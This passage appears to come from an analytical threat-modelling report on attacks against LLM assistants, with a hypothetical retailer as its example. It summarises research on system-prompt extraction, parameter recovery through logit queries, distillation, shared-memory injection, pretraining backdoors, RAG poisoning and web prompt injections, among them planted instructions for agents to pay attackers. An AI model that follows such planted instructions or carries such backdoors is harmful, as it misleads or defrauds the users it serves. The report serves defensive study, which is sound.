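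Dunmoor should assume that customers can learn the gist of its system prompt. If the prompt tells the assistant to waive the return fee for anyone who mentions a lawyer, some customers will mention one to avoid the fee. Zheng and colleagues regard extracting the prompt as the first stage of a longer attack, because the prompt can reveal exceptions to the refusal rules and how the tools are set up.

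### Recovering part of the model

Carlini and colleagues wanted the model's parameters. Their attack relies on a fact about the last step of the computation. A model turns the text so far, p, into an internal state g(p), a list of h numbers. It then multiplies this state by a matrix E to get a score, called a logit, for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary:

z = E · g(p), where E has l rows and h columns.

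The vocabulary is much larger than the internal state. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while h, the dimension of the internal state, is typically a few thousand. So although the logit vector z has l entries, one for each token, every z the model can produce lies in a space of at most h dimensions.

An attacker who collects the scores for n different prompts can put them side by side in a matrix Q. Then Q = E · H, where the columns of H are the internal states, so the rank of Q (the number of independent columns) can't exceed h. It equals h if E and H both have rank h, as they almost always do once n is larger than h. Rounding errors slightly distort Q, so the attacker looks for a sharp drop in its singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with h = 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. The same calculation also gives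 E, up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix.

The researchers knew of no commercial interface that returned scores for every token. Several returned probabilities for the few most likely tokens and accepted a logit bias, so a user could push other tokens into the visible list and reconstruct the full set of scores over many queries. The researchers recovered the full output projection matrix, E, of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. Finding the hidden dimension, h, of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost under $200, and they estimated that recovering its full matrix would cost under $2,000.

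This is a small part of a model, and nobody could run a chatbot from it. But obtaining it shows that an attacker can go from black-box to slightly grey-box knowledge through purchases alone. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers told them about the attack, making it harder or more expensive.

By 2026 the companies were more worried about distillation, which copies a model's abilities without copying its parameters. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), three US agencies made similar accusations against six China-based firms in September. OpenAI's *Disrupting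 a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who got its models to reproduce their protected reasoning, the text a model generates to work through a problem before its final answer. The operators did not break any encryption or enter a database.

These accounts come from accusers who compete with the firms they name or want to restrict those firms. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China has rejected the allegations. For an attacker model, who ran the campaigns matters less than the fact that query access was enough to run them.

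### Forbidden output and other people's data

Some users want output for their own use that the developer or operator has forbidden, and a successful jailbreak is enough to get it. Others want another person's data, or want the system to do something they aren't authorized to do. For them, getting the model to comply only helps if the surrounding software lets it reach the data or take the action.

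Suppose a Dunmoor customer completely jailbreaks the model and gets it to request another customer's orders. The login check still blocks the tool call. The same jailbreak would have worked for someone who wanted a phishing email. A jailbreak success rate therefore estimates Dunmoor's exposure to users who want text the model is trained to refuse, but is almost no use for estimating its exposure to users who want other customers' data.

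Dunmoor's safeguards may only send a person who wants forbidden text elsewhere, because they can try another company's assistant or download a model with its refusals removed, but someone who wants Dunmoor's customer records has to attack Dunmoor.

Memorised secrets are an exception to this division. The credentials in *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* belonged to other people, but they were stored in the model's weights, so a user could reach them without passing a login check. Distillers fit neither description well. Many of their requests are for ordinary, permitted work, but they violate the provider's terms on who may use the service and for what.

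### The malicious tenant

The malicious tenant in Deng and colleagues' scheme is a user with query access who shares one installation of the agent with many other people, separated from them only by software.

What a black-box user can reach depends on what the tenants share. If they share only the model's weights, one tenant's ordinary query doesn't affect the others. A shared machine is riskier when the agent can run commands, since a badly configured sandbox (the enclosure meant to confine those commands) may give one tenant access to the host's files. Deng and colleagues report that such misconfigurations are frequent, although they didn't measure an attack from one tenant on another.

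Their definition assumes that the tenant has to break through a barrier. When tenants share a memory, there may be no barrier to break.

### Query-only memory injection

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MINJA, the experiment behind the 98.2% that Chu cites. The agents in the study save each past query along with the reasoning it led to. For each new query, an agent retrieves the three to five most similar records and uses them as worked examples. All users share one store of records. The attacker can't edit the store or tamper with anyone else's queries.

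The attacker chooses a victim term, such as one patient's identifier, and a target term, such as another patient's. The attacker wants the agent to answer later questions about the first patient with the second patient's data. To do this, the attacker sends ordinary-looking questions about the first patient with a false reason for looking under the second. If the agent accepts the reason, it writes the redirection into its own reasoning and saves it. The attacker then repeats the question, including less of the false reason each time, while the agent copies the redirection from its earlier records. Eventually those records include an innocent question paired with the agent's corrupted reasoning.

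The researchers tested three agents: a medical-records agent on two hospital databases, a shopping agent, and a question-answering agent. They ran all three with GPT-4, and the shopping and question-answering agents with GPT-4o as well. Each configuration had nine victim-target pairs. For each pair, they mixed 10 or 15 attack queries with 30 or 50 harmless ones, then asked new questions containing the victim term.

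Chu's figure is correct, but it measures only the first half of the attack. On average, 98.2% of attack queries led the agent to produce the corrupted reasoning that the attacker wanted it to save. The agent then used that reasoning to answer 76.8% of victims' later questions. This second figure, the attack success rate, ranged from 57.0% for swapped patients to 98.9% for the shopping agent on GPT-4o.

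The main experiment is limited because its harmless queries had nothing to do with the victim term, so the false records had little competition. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the medical attack with a store that already held six legitimate records, two of them about the victim. On GPT-4o-mini, attack success fell from 62% with an empty store to 6.67%. On a small Llama model, it fell from 52.94% to zero.

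This result is limited because Sunil and colleagues used a single pair of patients and only two attack queries before each test, and their agent compared queries letter by letter, not by meaning. Dong and colleagues had also varied the number of harmless records. As it rose from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one hospital database but stayed above 80% on the other and on the shopping site. The attack probably works best on subjects with few correct records in the store, such as new patients, and an average over well-documented subjects would hide that.

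The more important assumption is that users share a memory store. Dong and colleagues call this design common and cite several research agents that use it. They also cite a ChatGPT setting called "Improve the model for everyone". This is a poor example because the setting lets OpenAI train on conversations but doesn't let one user's session retrieve another's memories. For systems that give each user a separate store, they suggest that the attacker could hijack the victim's account. But someone who can log in as the victim is no longer the black-box user the paper started with, so separate stores do stop the original attacker.

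Dunmoor keeps a separate case summary for each customer, so a customer who plants a falsehood through the chat box corrupts only their own summary. If its engineers pooled solved cases for the assistant to learn from, every customer could write into other customers' sessions. The engineers might see this change as a way to improve answers and not think to revise the attacker model. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, a broader study of memory poisoning, found that agents designed to write and retrieve memories more aggressively were easier to exploit.

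### What this attacker cannot do alone

If each user's memory is kept separate and permissions are enforced outside the model, a black-box user can't put text into anyone else's session, edit the pages the assistant retrieves, change the weights other customers use, or make a tool accept someone else's identity. They can still learn a lot about the system, misuse its output, run up its bills and copy some of its abilities. What they learn may be useful to someone who can also write web pages.

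### Whether rate limits, account checks and logs contain the user

Operators often answer concerns about hostile users by pointing out that they can limit queries, verify accounts and keep logs. How well these measures work depends mainly on how many queries the attack needs.

Zhang and colleagues needed at most 105 queries to extract a prompt, and 33 of the 41 models in *Just Ask* gave an answer that counted as a success after a single direct request. MINJA needed 10 or 15 attack queries per victim, each with a few shortened repeats. A query limit strict enough to prevent these attacks would also block a customer who had many questions about a complicated pump. Dong and colleagues add that several attackers could split the work.

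Limits and checks should work better against distillation because it needs many exchanges, but attackers spread those exchanges across many accounts. The figures that Anthropic published in February average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed. Resellers ran the accounts in large networks, one with more than 20,000 at once, and replaced any that Anthropic banned. In a CNBC interview relayed by Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, said that the problem is very hard to stop completely but worth slowing down. Some buyers avoid account checks altogether, since Tom's Hardware reports that foreign actors have bought logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts.

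Anthropic used logs to help with attribution, linking accounts through shared payment methods, synchronised timing and network addresses. It detected MiniMax's campaign before the resulting model came out, but the campaign still obtained over 13 million exchanges. The individual prompts looked harmless, and analysts could see the campaign only by comparing many accounts.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) claims that new defences have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. The company calls the evidence early, and any such estimate can miss undetected harvesting. Even so, the reported drop suggests that a determined provider can make bulk copying much less productive.

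A small attack gives analysts much less to compare. Dong and colleagues tried using GPT-4o to screen individual queries for MINJA. A screening prompt written for the medical agent caught 131 of 135 attack queries on one hospital database and none of 135 on the shopping site. A general prompt caught 53 of the 135 on the shopping site, but on the hospital database it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries. *MemIncept*, a later attack, uses queries that look benign individually and mislead the agent only in combination, so screening them one at a time would be even harder.

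Rate limits and account checks therefore make attacks that need many queries harder, and logs help to explain an attack afterwards. None of these measures would reliably stop a patient customer with 15 well-chosen questions. Dunmoor's login check on each tool call protects its customer records better, because it refuses every unauthorised request, including the first.

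## Poisoners whose pages enter training data

An attacker can try to influence a language model without sending it a message, by publishing text and waiting for a developer to collect it for training. In the notation above, this attacker's W contains pages on the public web. Their O is empty until the developer releases the model and the attacker can query it like anyone else. They don't know which pages the developer will collect, so they have less control than the term "training data control" suggests.

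Some of these attackers want to plant a backdoor, a behaviour the model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Others want the model to repeat a false claim to anyone who asks about the subject, which doesn't require a trigger. The text has to pass through the same steps in both cases.

| Step | Who decides | What the poisoner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the text | The poisoner, unless a site's moderators remove it | Choose the site, the wording and the number of copies |
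| Crawling | Whoever runs the crawler | Make the pages easy for crawlers to find and read |
| Filtering and removal of duplicates | The developer | Vary the wording and test it on filters that developers have published |
| Training on the text | The developer | Nothing |
| Later training, for helpfulness and safety | The developer | Nothing directly, though some planted behaviours last better than others |
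| Triggering | Whoever writes the model's input | Choose a trigger that people write anyway, or put it where the system will read it |

The poisoner controls only the first step, and even there moderators may intervene.

### Two routes into published datasets

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already edit the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues asked how an outsider could gain that access, and found two routes that didn't depend on guessing which pages someone would collect.

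The first, split-view poisoning, relies on content changing after somebody has indexed it. Publishers of large image collections often distribute only web addresses and captions, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Researchers then download each image from its original site, sometimes years later. If a site's owner has let the domain name lapse, anyone can buy it and serve a different image from the old address.

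In 2023, an attacker could buy enough lapsed domains to control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its about 400 million images, for no more than $60 a year. Researchers bought a few lapsed domains for each of ten collections, served only error messages from them, and counted over 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. In a simulated attack on their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, made the trained model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. The researchers looked for signs that somebody had already used the method and found none.

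In the second route, frontrunning, an attacker edits a page shortly before it is copied into a snapshot. Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site and instead publishes regular snapshots, which developers use for training. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit copied before then stays in that snapshot permanently. The snapshot process copied articles in a predictable order, and Carlini and colleagues could predict to within about half an hour when most articles would be copied. From the records of past edits, they estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

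The researchers made no edits, and their estimate ignores the bans and rate limits that would stop anyone who tried to vandalise the whole encyclopedia. But English Wikipedia has millions of articles, so even a tiny part of the estimated 6.5% would amount to hundreds of documents.

After the researchers warned them, the publishers of six image collections added cryptographic hashes, which let a downloader check that an image is identical to the one originally indexed. The researchers also added this check to the most popular download tool. The check also rejects images with harmless changes. In one collection of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Three collections published after the warning had no hashes. For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot so that trusted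 editors could remove vandalism first.

Hashes do little to protect developers of language models, who get much of their text from Common Crawl, a public archive that stores copies of the pages it visits. Changing a page after the visit doesn't affect the stored copy, so the split-view trick fails. But an attacker can still get poisoned text into the archive by putting it on the page before the crawler arrives, and hashes can't catch this because there is no earlier, trusted version to compare with.

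### A fixed number of documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) argued that a percentage of the training data is the wrong measure of a poisoner's power, though researchers had generally used it until then. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard training set had about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

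The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document contained a passage of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it without further training. They didn't observe a successful attack with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size.

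To see why this matters, let D be the number of tokens in the training set, N the number of poisoned documents and L their average length. The poisoned fraction is

f = N × L / D.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the smallest model, but only 0.00016% of the 260 billion used to train the largest. If success had depended on this percentage, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 for the largest.

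| Training set | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed at a fixed 0.0035% | Documents needed at a fixed 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 250 | 7,100 |
| 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | 5,400 | 155,000 |
| 11 trillion tokens | 0.000004% | 229,000 | 6.5 million |

The last row uses the 11 trillion tokens that, according to Carlini and colleagues, a model with 500 billion parameters would ideally need. This row is an extrapolation, since Souly's team tested models only up to 13 billion parameters. If the fixed count held at that size, an attacker would need 250 documents, whereas a fixed fraction of 0.1% would require millions. A larger training set would then help the attacker, because it offers more places to put poisoned text without raising the number of documents required.

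Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models make up for the dilution by learning more from each example. They found the same pattern with a second behaviour, switching from English to German, when they resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model. The pattern also held when they poisoned fine-tuning data, even as they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

Anthropic's summary limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. But gibberish wouldn't be low-stakes for Dunmoor if somebody made its name the trigger. The company's assistant might become useless while the model's other customers noticed nothing. Clean pages about Dunmoor would presumably weaken such a trigger, but the experiments didn't test a trigger that also appears in ordinary text.

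### Survival through later training

After this first stage, called pretraining, developers train a model further before releasing it. They usually use supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then training on human preferences (often with direct preference optimisation, or DPO), and increasingly reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check. Any of these stages could remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues say they didn't test this, although later papers sometimes cite them as if they had. They did find that further pretraining on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

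Other evidence on whether poisoning survives later training is mixed. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the earlier paper *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* tested four kinds of attack that poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data. The attacks that produced gibberish, instilled false beliefs or stole the prompt all measurably outlasted fine-tuning and DPO, while a trigger that unlocked forbidden answers didn't persist as strongly. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that clean DPO deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. Web poisoners can't reach that stage, so the result doesn't settle what happens to a backdoor planted during pretraining.

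In the most direct test, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tried to make a command-line agent download and run an attacker's program whenever it encountered the trigger. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, poisoning only the pretraining text, then applied clean fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning.

With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the backdoor survived all three stages. One trigger was a rare string that the attacker has to place somewhere the agent will read. With this trigger, the largest model produced the harmful command 1.8% of the time on a single attempt, and at least once in 32 attempts on 10.5% of prompts. The other trigger was a kind of file path that one company's machines might naturally contain, so the victim's own request could supply it. With that trigger, the rates were 50.9% on a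 single attempt and 92.7% over 32 attempts.

The gap between the two triggers probably overstates the natural trigger's advantage. The natural trigger's test prompts were requests to set up software, where downloading a script is plausible, whereas the researchers removed such requests from the other test set. Even so, clean models never produced the attacker's command, so the poisoning clearly caused it. Poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose also worked far better than imitation chat transcripts, so a developer who filters out only text that looks like a transcript would miss the more effective documents.

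This is the strongest evidence so far that a poisoning attack worse than gibberish can survive. But 0.1% was roughly half a million documents in this experiment. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents, the rare trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts given 32 attempts. With 250, neither trigger worked in any of the five models they tried.

This experiment can't show whether the behaviour needs a fixed number of documents. Hu's documents averaged about 200 tokens, much shorter than Souly's, so 2,500 of them contained about as much text as Souly's 250. The runs at these lower doses also used only one model per setting, and results at the full dose varied a lot between otherwise identical models, from 3.8% to 20.0% for the rare trigger in the largest size. The experiment does suggest that 250 is the wrong number to assume for a complex behaviour.

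Hu and colleagues also found that attack success rose with model size, and they expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. Those models are orders of magnitude larger than those tested, and their developers often add a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that gives more weight to high-quality text. No one in these studies planted a backdoor in the pretraining of a deployed commercial model and checked whether it remained at release.

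### Getting through a real pipeline

All of those experiments began with the poisoned documents already in the training set. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how many such documents an outsider could get into a training set by posting comments on other people's websites. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced existing comments in archived pages with short question-and-answer pairs. They then ran the pages through the published tools used to build Dolma 3, an open training set.

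They found comment sections on 3.4% of crawled pages. When software extracted the plain text from those pages, 71.9% of the planted comments were still there. Rule-based filters, a language filter and a quality filter then left 5.5% of the pages. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training set:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages would have to try about 190,000. Most of those attempts would fail only because the page has no comment section. An attacker who skipped such pages would need to place about 6,300 comments, which is well within the capacity of existing automated spam.

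The estimate leaves out much of what would stop that spam, including moderators and software that blocks bots. Under a quarter of the pages with comments accepted them without an account. The estimate also covers only one pipeline, and commercial developers may filter differently. But the filters did little to stop the spam. They evaluate whole pages, and pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often (7.2%) than pages with the spam. Knowing about the filters didn't help an attacker much either. When Graf and colleagues had a language model revise comments over several rounds using feedback from the pipeline, survival didn't rise significantly.

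An attack can fail entirely if the poisoner chooses the wrong kind of content. The researchers also considered online adverts, because an advertiser can put text on thousands of sites at once. In the pages that crawlers saved, almost all the adverts were empty placeholders, and none contained the advertiser's text.

The two results together don't show that 6,300 comments would backdoor a model. Souly's 250 documents were long and mostly gibberish, while these comments averaged 37.5 words, each on a page of somebody else's text. Graf and colleagues didn't test whether 250 such pages could plant a trigger.

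Some developers also have a language model rewrite scraped pages in cleaner prose before training on them. In Graf's test of this, the random strings that a gibberish backdoor needs survived in 1.2% of documents, and the trigger for a jailbreak backdoor survived in 6.7%. Plain assertions that one company's products were better than another's survived in 65.3%. Such rewriting would therefore stop most of the backdoors that researchers have studied, but not most propaganda.

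### False claims without a trigger

False claims are harder to filter out than made-up triggers, but they are also harder to teach a model. A made-up trigger appears nowhere else in the training data, so no other text contradicts what the model learns about it, whereas a claim about a well-known company competes with everything else written about that company. We therefore can't infer much from the 250-document result about how much propaganda it takes to change a model's answers.

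Graf and colleagues measured the effect on small models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, by checking which of two rival companies a model preferred in otherwise identical sentences. In the largest model, poisoning 0.1% of the tokens raised the preference for the favoured company from 52.5% to 71.5%. After ordinary fine-tuning, the poisoned model's preference was 54.0%, against 51.3% for a clean one. Fine-tuning also removed more of the effect in larger models than in smaller ones. Hu and colleagues found the opposite for their backdoor, perhaps because fine-tuning rarely includes the trigger and so does little to remove the backdoor.

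Outside the laboratory, most of the concern has been about the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian propaganda in huge quantities. *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, calls the practice "LLM grooming" but describes the intent to influence chatbots only as potential. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, reports that chatbots were citing the network's pages as sources.

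This isn't good evidence of an effect on training. A chatbot that links to a page has probably just fetched it, so it would stop citing the page if the operator blocked the site. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, described the network as infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", in a passage quoted by Meduza (2025).

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for evidence in training data itself. Common Crawl had archived only 37 of the network's English-language articles by November 2024, but about 40,000 a year later. To test whether archived propaganda reaches models, the researchers gave the opening of a known article to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, and checked whether it reproduced the rest. The model completed a 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT almost word for word. The article made a false claim about American biological laboratories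 in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times.

The same test failed for a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. The archive also held many pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms, but the ones the researchers checked contained no article text because the sites load their articles with JavaScript, which the crawler doesn't run. The network's press releases didn't depend on JavaScript, and the model could recite one of them. These failures support the point that a poisoner's success depends partly on choices, such as how to build a website, that may have had nothing to do with AI.

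DFRLab concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data. The RT result shows that a false article probably got through Meta's filters and that the model memorised it. But it doesn't show that a chatbot built on the model would assert the article's claim to someone who asked about it, since a model can also memorise text it has learned to treat as false. The Doppelgänger result also doesn't rule out an influence too diffuse to appear as word-for-word recall.

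The test couldn't measure the Pravda network's own effect, because the model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles.

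## Poisoners whose pages are retrieved by a working assistant

Someone who posts on a repair forum that Dunmoor's assistant searches can change an answer on the day the search first returns the post, without waiting for a new model to be trained. This attacker has resource control but needs no account with Dunmoor, and may know nothing about the assistant beyond public facts. A forum member's O is usually empty, but someone who runs their own website can see in the server's records which pages an assistant has fetched.

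### Four conditions for success

A planted page does harm only if all of the following happen:

- The search finds the page and ranks it high enough for the assistant to use it.
- The planted text survives the software that prepares the page, and reaches the model's context.
- The model acts on the text by repeating it, giving it weight or following it.
- The system's permissions allow whatever the model then tries to do.

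Call the probabilities p₁ to p₄, each assuming that the earlier conditions have held. The chance that one relevant question leads to harm is then

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄.

Suppose a forum post is retrieved for 10% of questions about a jammed impeller, its text reaches the model 80% of the time, and the model follows it 4% of the time. These first three factors multiply to 0.0032, or about one question in 300. If the post tells the assistant to email the conversation to a stranger, p₄ is 0 in a customer's session and 1 in a staff session, because only staff sessions can send mail to arbitrary addresses.

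The way an assistant turns a page into text affects p₂. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses for instructions aimed at AI systems. Site operators had written 9,731 of the instructions found, and had put over half of these in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends ahead of a page. An assistant that reads only the page itself never receives the instructions in the headers.

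Converting a page to plain text can also help the attacker. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of the injections they had found and asked 13 models to summarise the pages, giving them each page in four formats. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs when they received plain text, but in only 1.1% when they received the original HTML. The HTML shows that an instruction sits in an invisible part of the page, whereas in plain text it looks like any other sentence. Many of the HTML pages were too long for the models, and 20.3% of the HTML runs ended in an error, but excluding those runs would raise the 1.1% only to about 1.4%.

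### Why experiments often leave out the search

Many experiments put the planted text directly in front of the model, which sets p₁ and p₂ to 1. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) did this with simulated versions of 24 business services, such as mailboxes, ticket systems and customer databases. One model wrote hostile text, the test software inserted it into a record, and an agent came across it while doing an ordinary task. Across 215 scenarios, the attack success rate ranged from 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81% for Gemini 3 Flash.

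Dingeto and Leeney tested this way so that every model would face the same services and only the content of the responses would vary. A live search engine's results change from day to day, so two models tested a week apart might see different pages. Raising a hostile page in real search results would also expose real users to it.

The resulting figures mostly estimate p₃ for agents that already have permission to take the harmful action, and they tend to be high. Dingeto and Leeney filtered their scenarios beforehand with Claude Haiku 4.5, and they call the absolute rates an upper bound. The attacking model had up to five attempts, with feedback on its failures, and partial successes counted. Two kinds of attack succeeded at most 2% of the time because the user's request set an explicit limit, such as by telling the agent to update only a description.

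Leaving out the search makes little difference when a system reads everything it receives. An agent that sorts incoming mail will open the attacker's message, and Dunmoor's assistant will read any ticket that a staff member asks it about. But a forum post has to compete with every other page on the subject, so its p₁ may well be the smallest of the four factors.

### Three uses of a page

| Use | What goes wrong in the model | Permission the attack needs |
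|---|---|---|
| Supplying false facts | It treats a false statement as evidence | Permission to answer |
| Shaping recommendations | It gives one product or source too much weight | Permission to answer or, for a shopping agent, to buy |
| Giving instructions | It treats a stranger's text as a command | Access to whatever tool the instruction requires |

Restricting an assistant's permissions protects least against false facts, because every assistant is allowed to answer questions. Training a model to ignore instructions in web pages doesn't help either. A forum post claiming that running a pump dry will clear a jam contains no instruction to the assistant, and the assistant is supposed to learn about pumps from such posts.

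Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested this attack in *PoisonedRAG*, against systems that answer questions by looking up passages in a database. The attacker chooses a question and a wrong answer, then plants short texts in the database. One part of each text resembles the question, so that the search returns the text, and the other part leads the model to the wrong answer. When the attacker planted five texts per question in databases of millions of passages, the systems gave the wrong answer the attacker had chosen about 90% of the time.

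This attacker has to get planted texts retrieved despite competition from genuine ones, which takes surprisingly little knowledge. In the black-box version of the attack, they don't know the parameters of the retriever (the component that picks the passages) and can't send it queries. They copy the question into the planted text, which works because the retriever looks for passages similar to the question, and few passages are more similar to it than one that contains it.

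The attacker still has to predict what people will ask and have a way to add texts to the database. The systems also gave the model only the five closest passages, so five planted texts could crowd out every genuine one. The result therefore applies best to a company wiki or a forum's own search box. A public search engine also weighs factors such as a site's reputation and the links pointing to it, which copying the question doesn't improve.

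### Earning a place in public search results

Criminals have also tried to get past public search engines. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that the security company Zscaler found a website offering a fake Python library. Its makers had packed the page with hidden keywords to raise its search ranking, and had also hidden step-by-step instructions for AI agents to pay a small "license fee" in cryptocurrency.

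Zscaler gave an agent a web browser and a payment tool in a sandbox and ran it with 26 models, four of which paid. The attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the page asked for, so there is no sign that a real agent ever paid. The sandbox test doesn't show why. Perhaps few agents found the page, or those that did had no way to pay, or they ignored the instructions as most of the tested models did.

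Zscaler's second discovery was a fake site with instructions for agents to rank it first in their recommendations (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). Two models misjudged the site, but none did once Zscaler also gave them the genuine one. MINJA's false memories were also much less effective when the store already held correct records. An attacker who wants to influence recommendations would therefore do better to choose a subject on which the assistant will find few other pages.

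Legitimate businesses try this too. Khodayari and colleagues found 1,040 injections promoting a product or other content, on 35 hosts (roughly, websites). On a single host, 540 pages contained instructions for AI systems to treat them as the authoritative source on their subject and to trust no other. The security company Forcepoint found a page with instructions for assistants to credit the page's content to a particular consultant and encourage users to hire him, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*.

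### Counts on the public web

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026) reported that malicious injections on the public web rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google's researchers scanned several versions of Common Crawl, whose monthly snapshots each hold 2 to 3 billion pages. They first searched for familiar prompt-injection phrases, and most of the matches were articles about prompt injection. They then used Gemini to judge the intent of each match and checked the results by hand.

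The researchers sorted the real injections into harmless pranks, helpful guidance for AI summaries, search-engine optimisation, attempts to keep AI agents away, and malicious text. The malicious category covered data theft and destruction, such as commands to delete a user's files. Most of the malicious text looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and the researchers thought the simple deletion command they examined was unlikely to succeed.

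Google published no base counts, so the 32% rise could be from 100 injections to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. It suggests growing interest, but it doesn't show how likely an assistant is to come across a page containing one.

Khodayari and colleagues examined about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about 10 injections per million addresses. Site operators had written 80.6% of the injections on their own sites, while comments and other user posts accounted for only 1.8%. Hostile posts on somebody else's forum, the case that worries Dunmoor, were therefore rare.

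Searches of two other databases brought the total to 15,387. Khodayari and colleagues sorted these by apparent purpose, sometimes giving one injection several purposes.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by asking for junk output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Forbidding the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
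| Replacing the model's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

Many of these authors were defending themselves. A site owner who hides a request for random numbers may want to spoil the data of a company scraping the site without permission.

Both scans could find only text that used known phrases, mostly variants of "ignore previous instructions". They would miss a false claim about pump maintenance or a flattering product description that contained no such phrase. Their counts therefore include planted instructions and some cruder attempts at promotion, but not false facts like those planted in *PoisonedRAG*.

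### From planted text to harm

In Khodayari's summarising test, the models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. This rate overstates the harm, since following an instruction sometimes meant only answering in German. Small models reading plain text followed the instruction most often, in 8% of runs. In six runs, the model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

Differences in attack quality partly explain the gap between this 1.6% and the 32% to 81% in *AgentRedBench*. Most web injections openly tell the model to drop its task, which current models often recognise. Dingeto and Leeney's attacker wrote text that looked like routine business information, such as a note in a customer record giving a new address for account summaries. The low success rate of today's web injections therefore doesn't show how an assistant would cope with a careful attacker.

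Some of Forcepoint's ten payloads had more serious aims. One gave an agent complete instructions for making a $5,000 PayPal payment. Forcepoint reasonably takes this level of detail as a sign that the author meant the page for immediate use, but it does not show that the page ever had a victim. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint did think that identical wording on several domains pointed to organised tooling, but that inference is weak because people also copy pranks and anti-scraping notices from each other. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of all injections, including the defensive ones.

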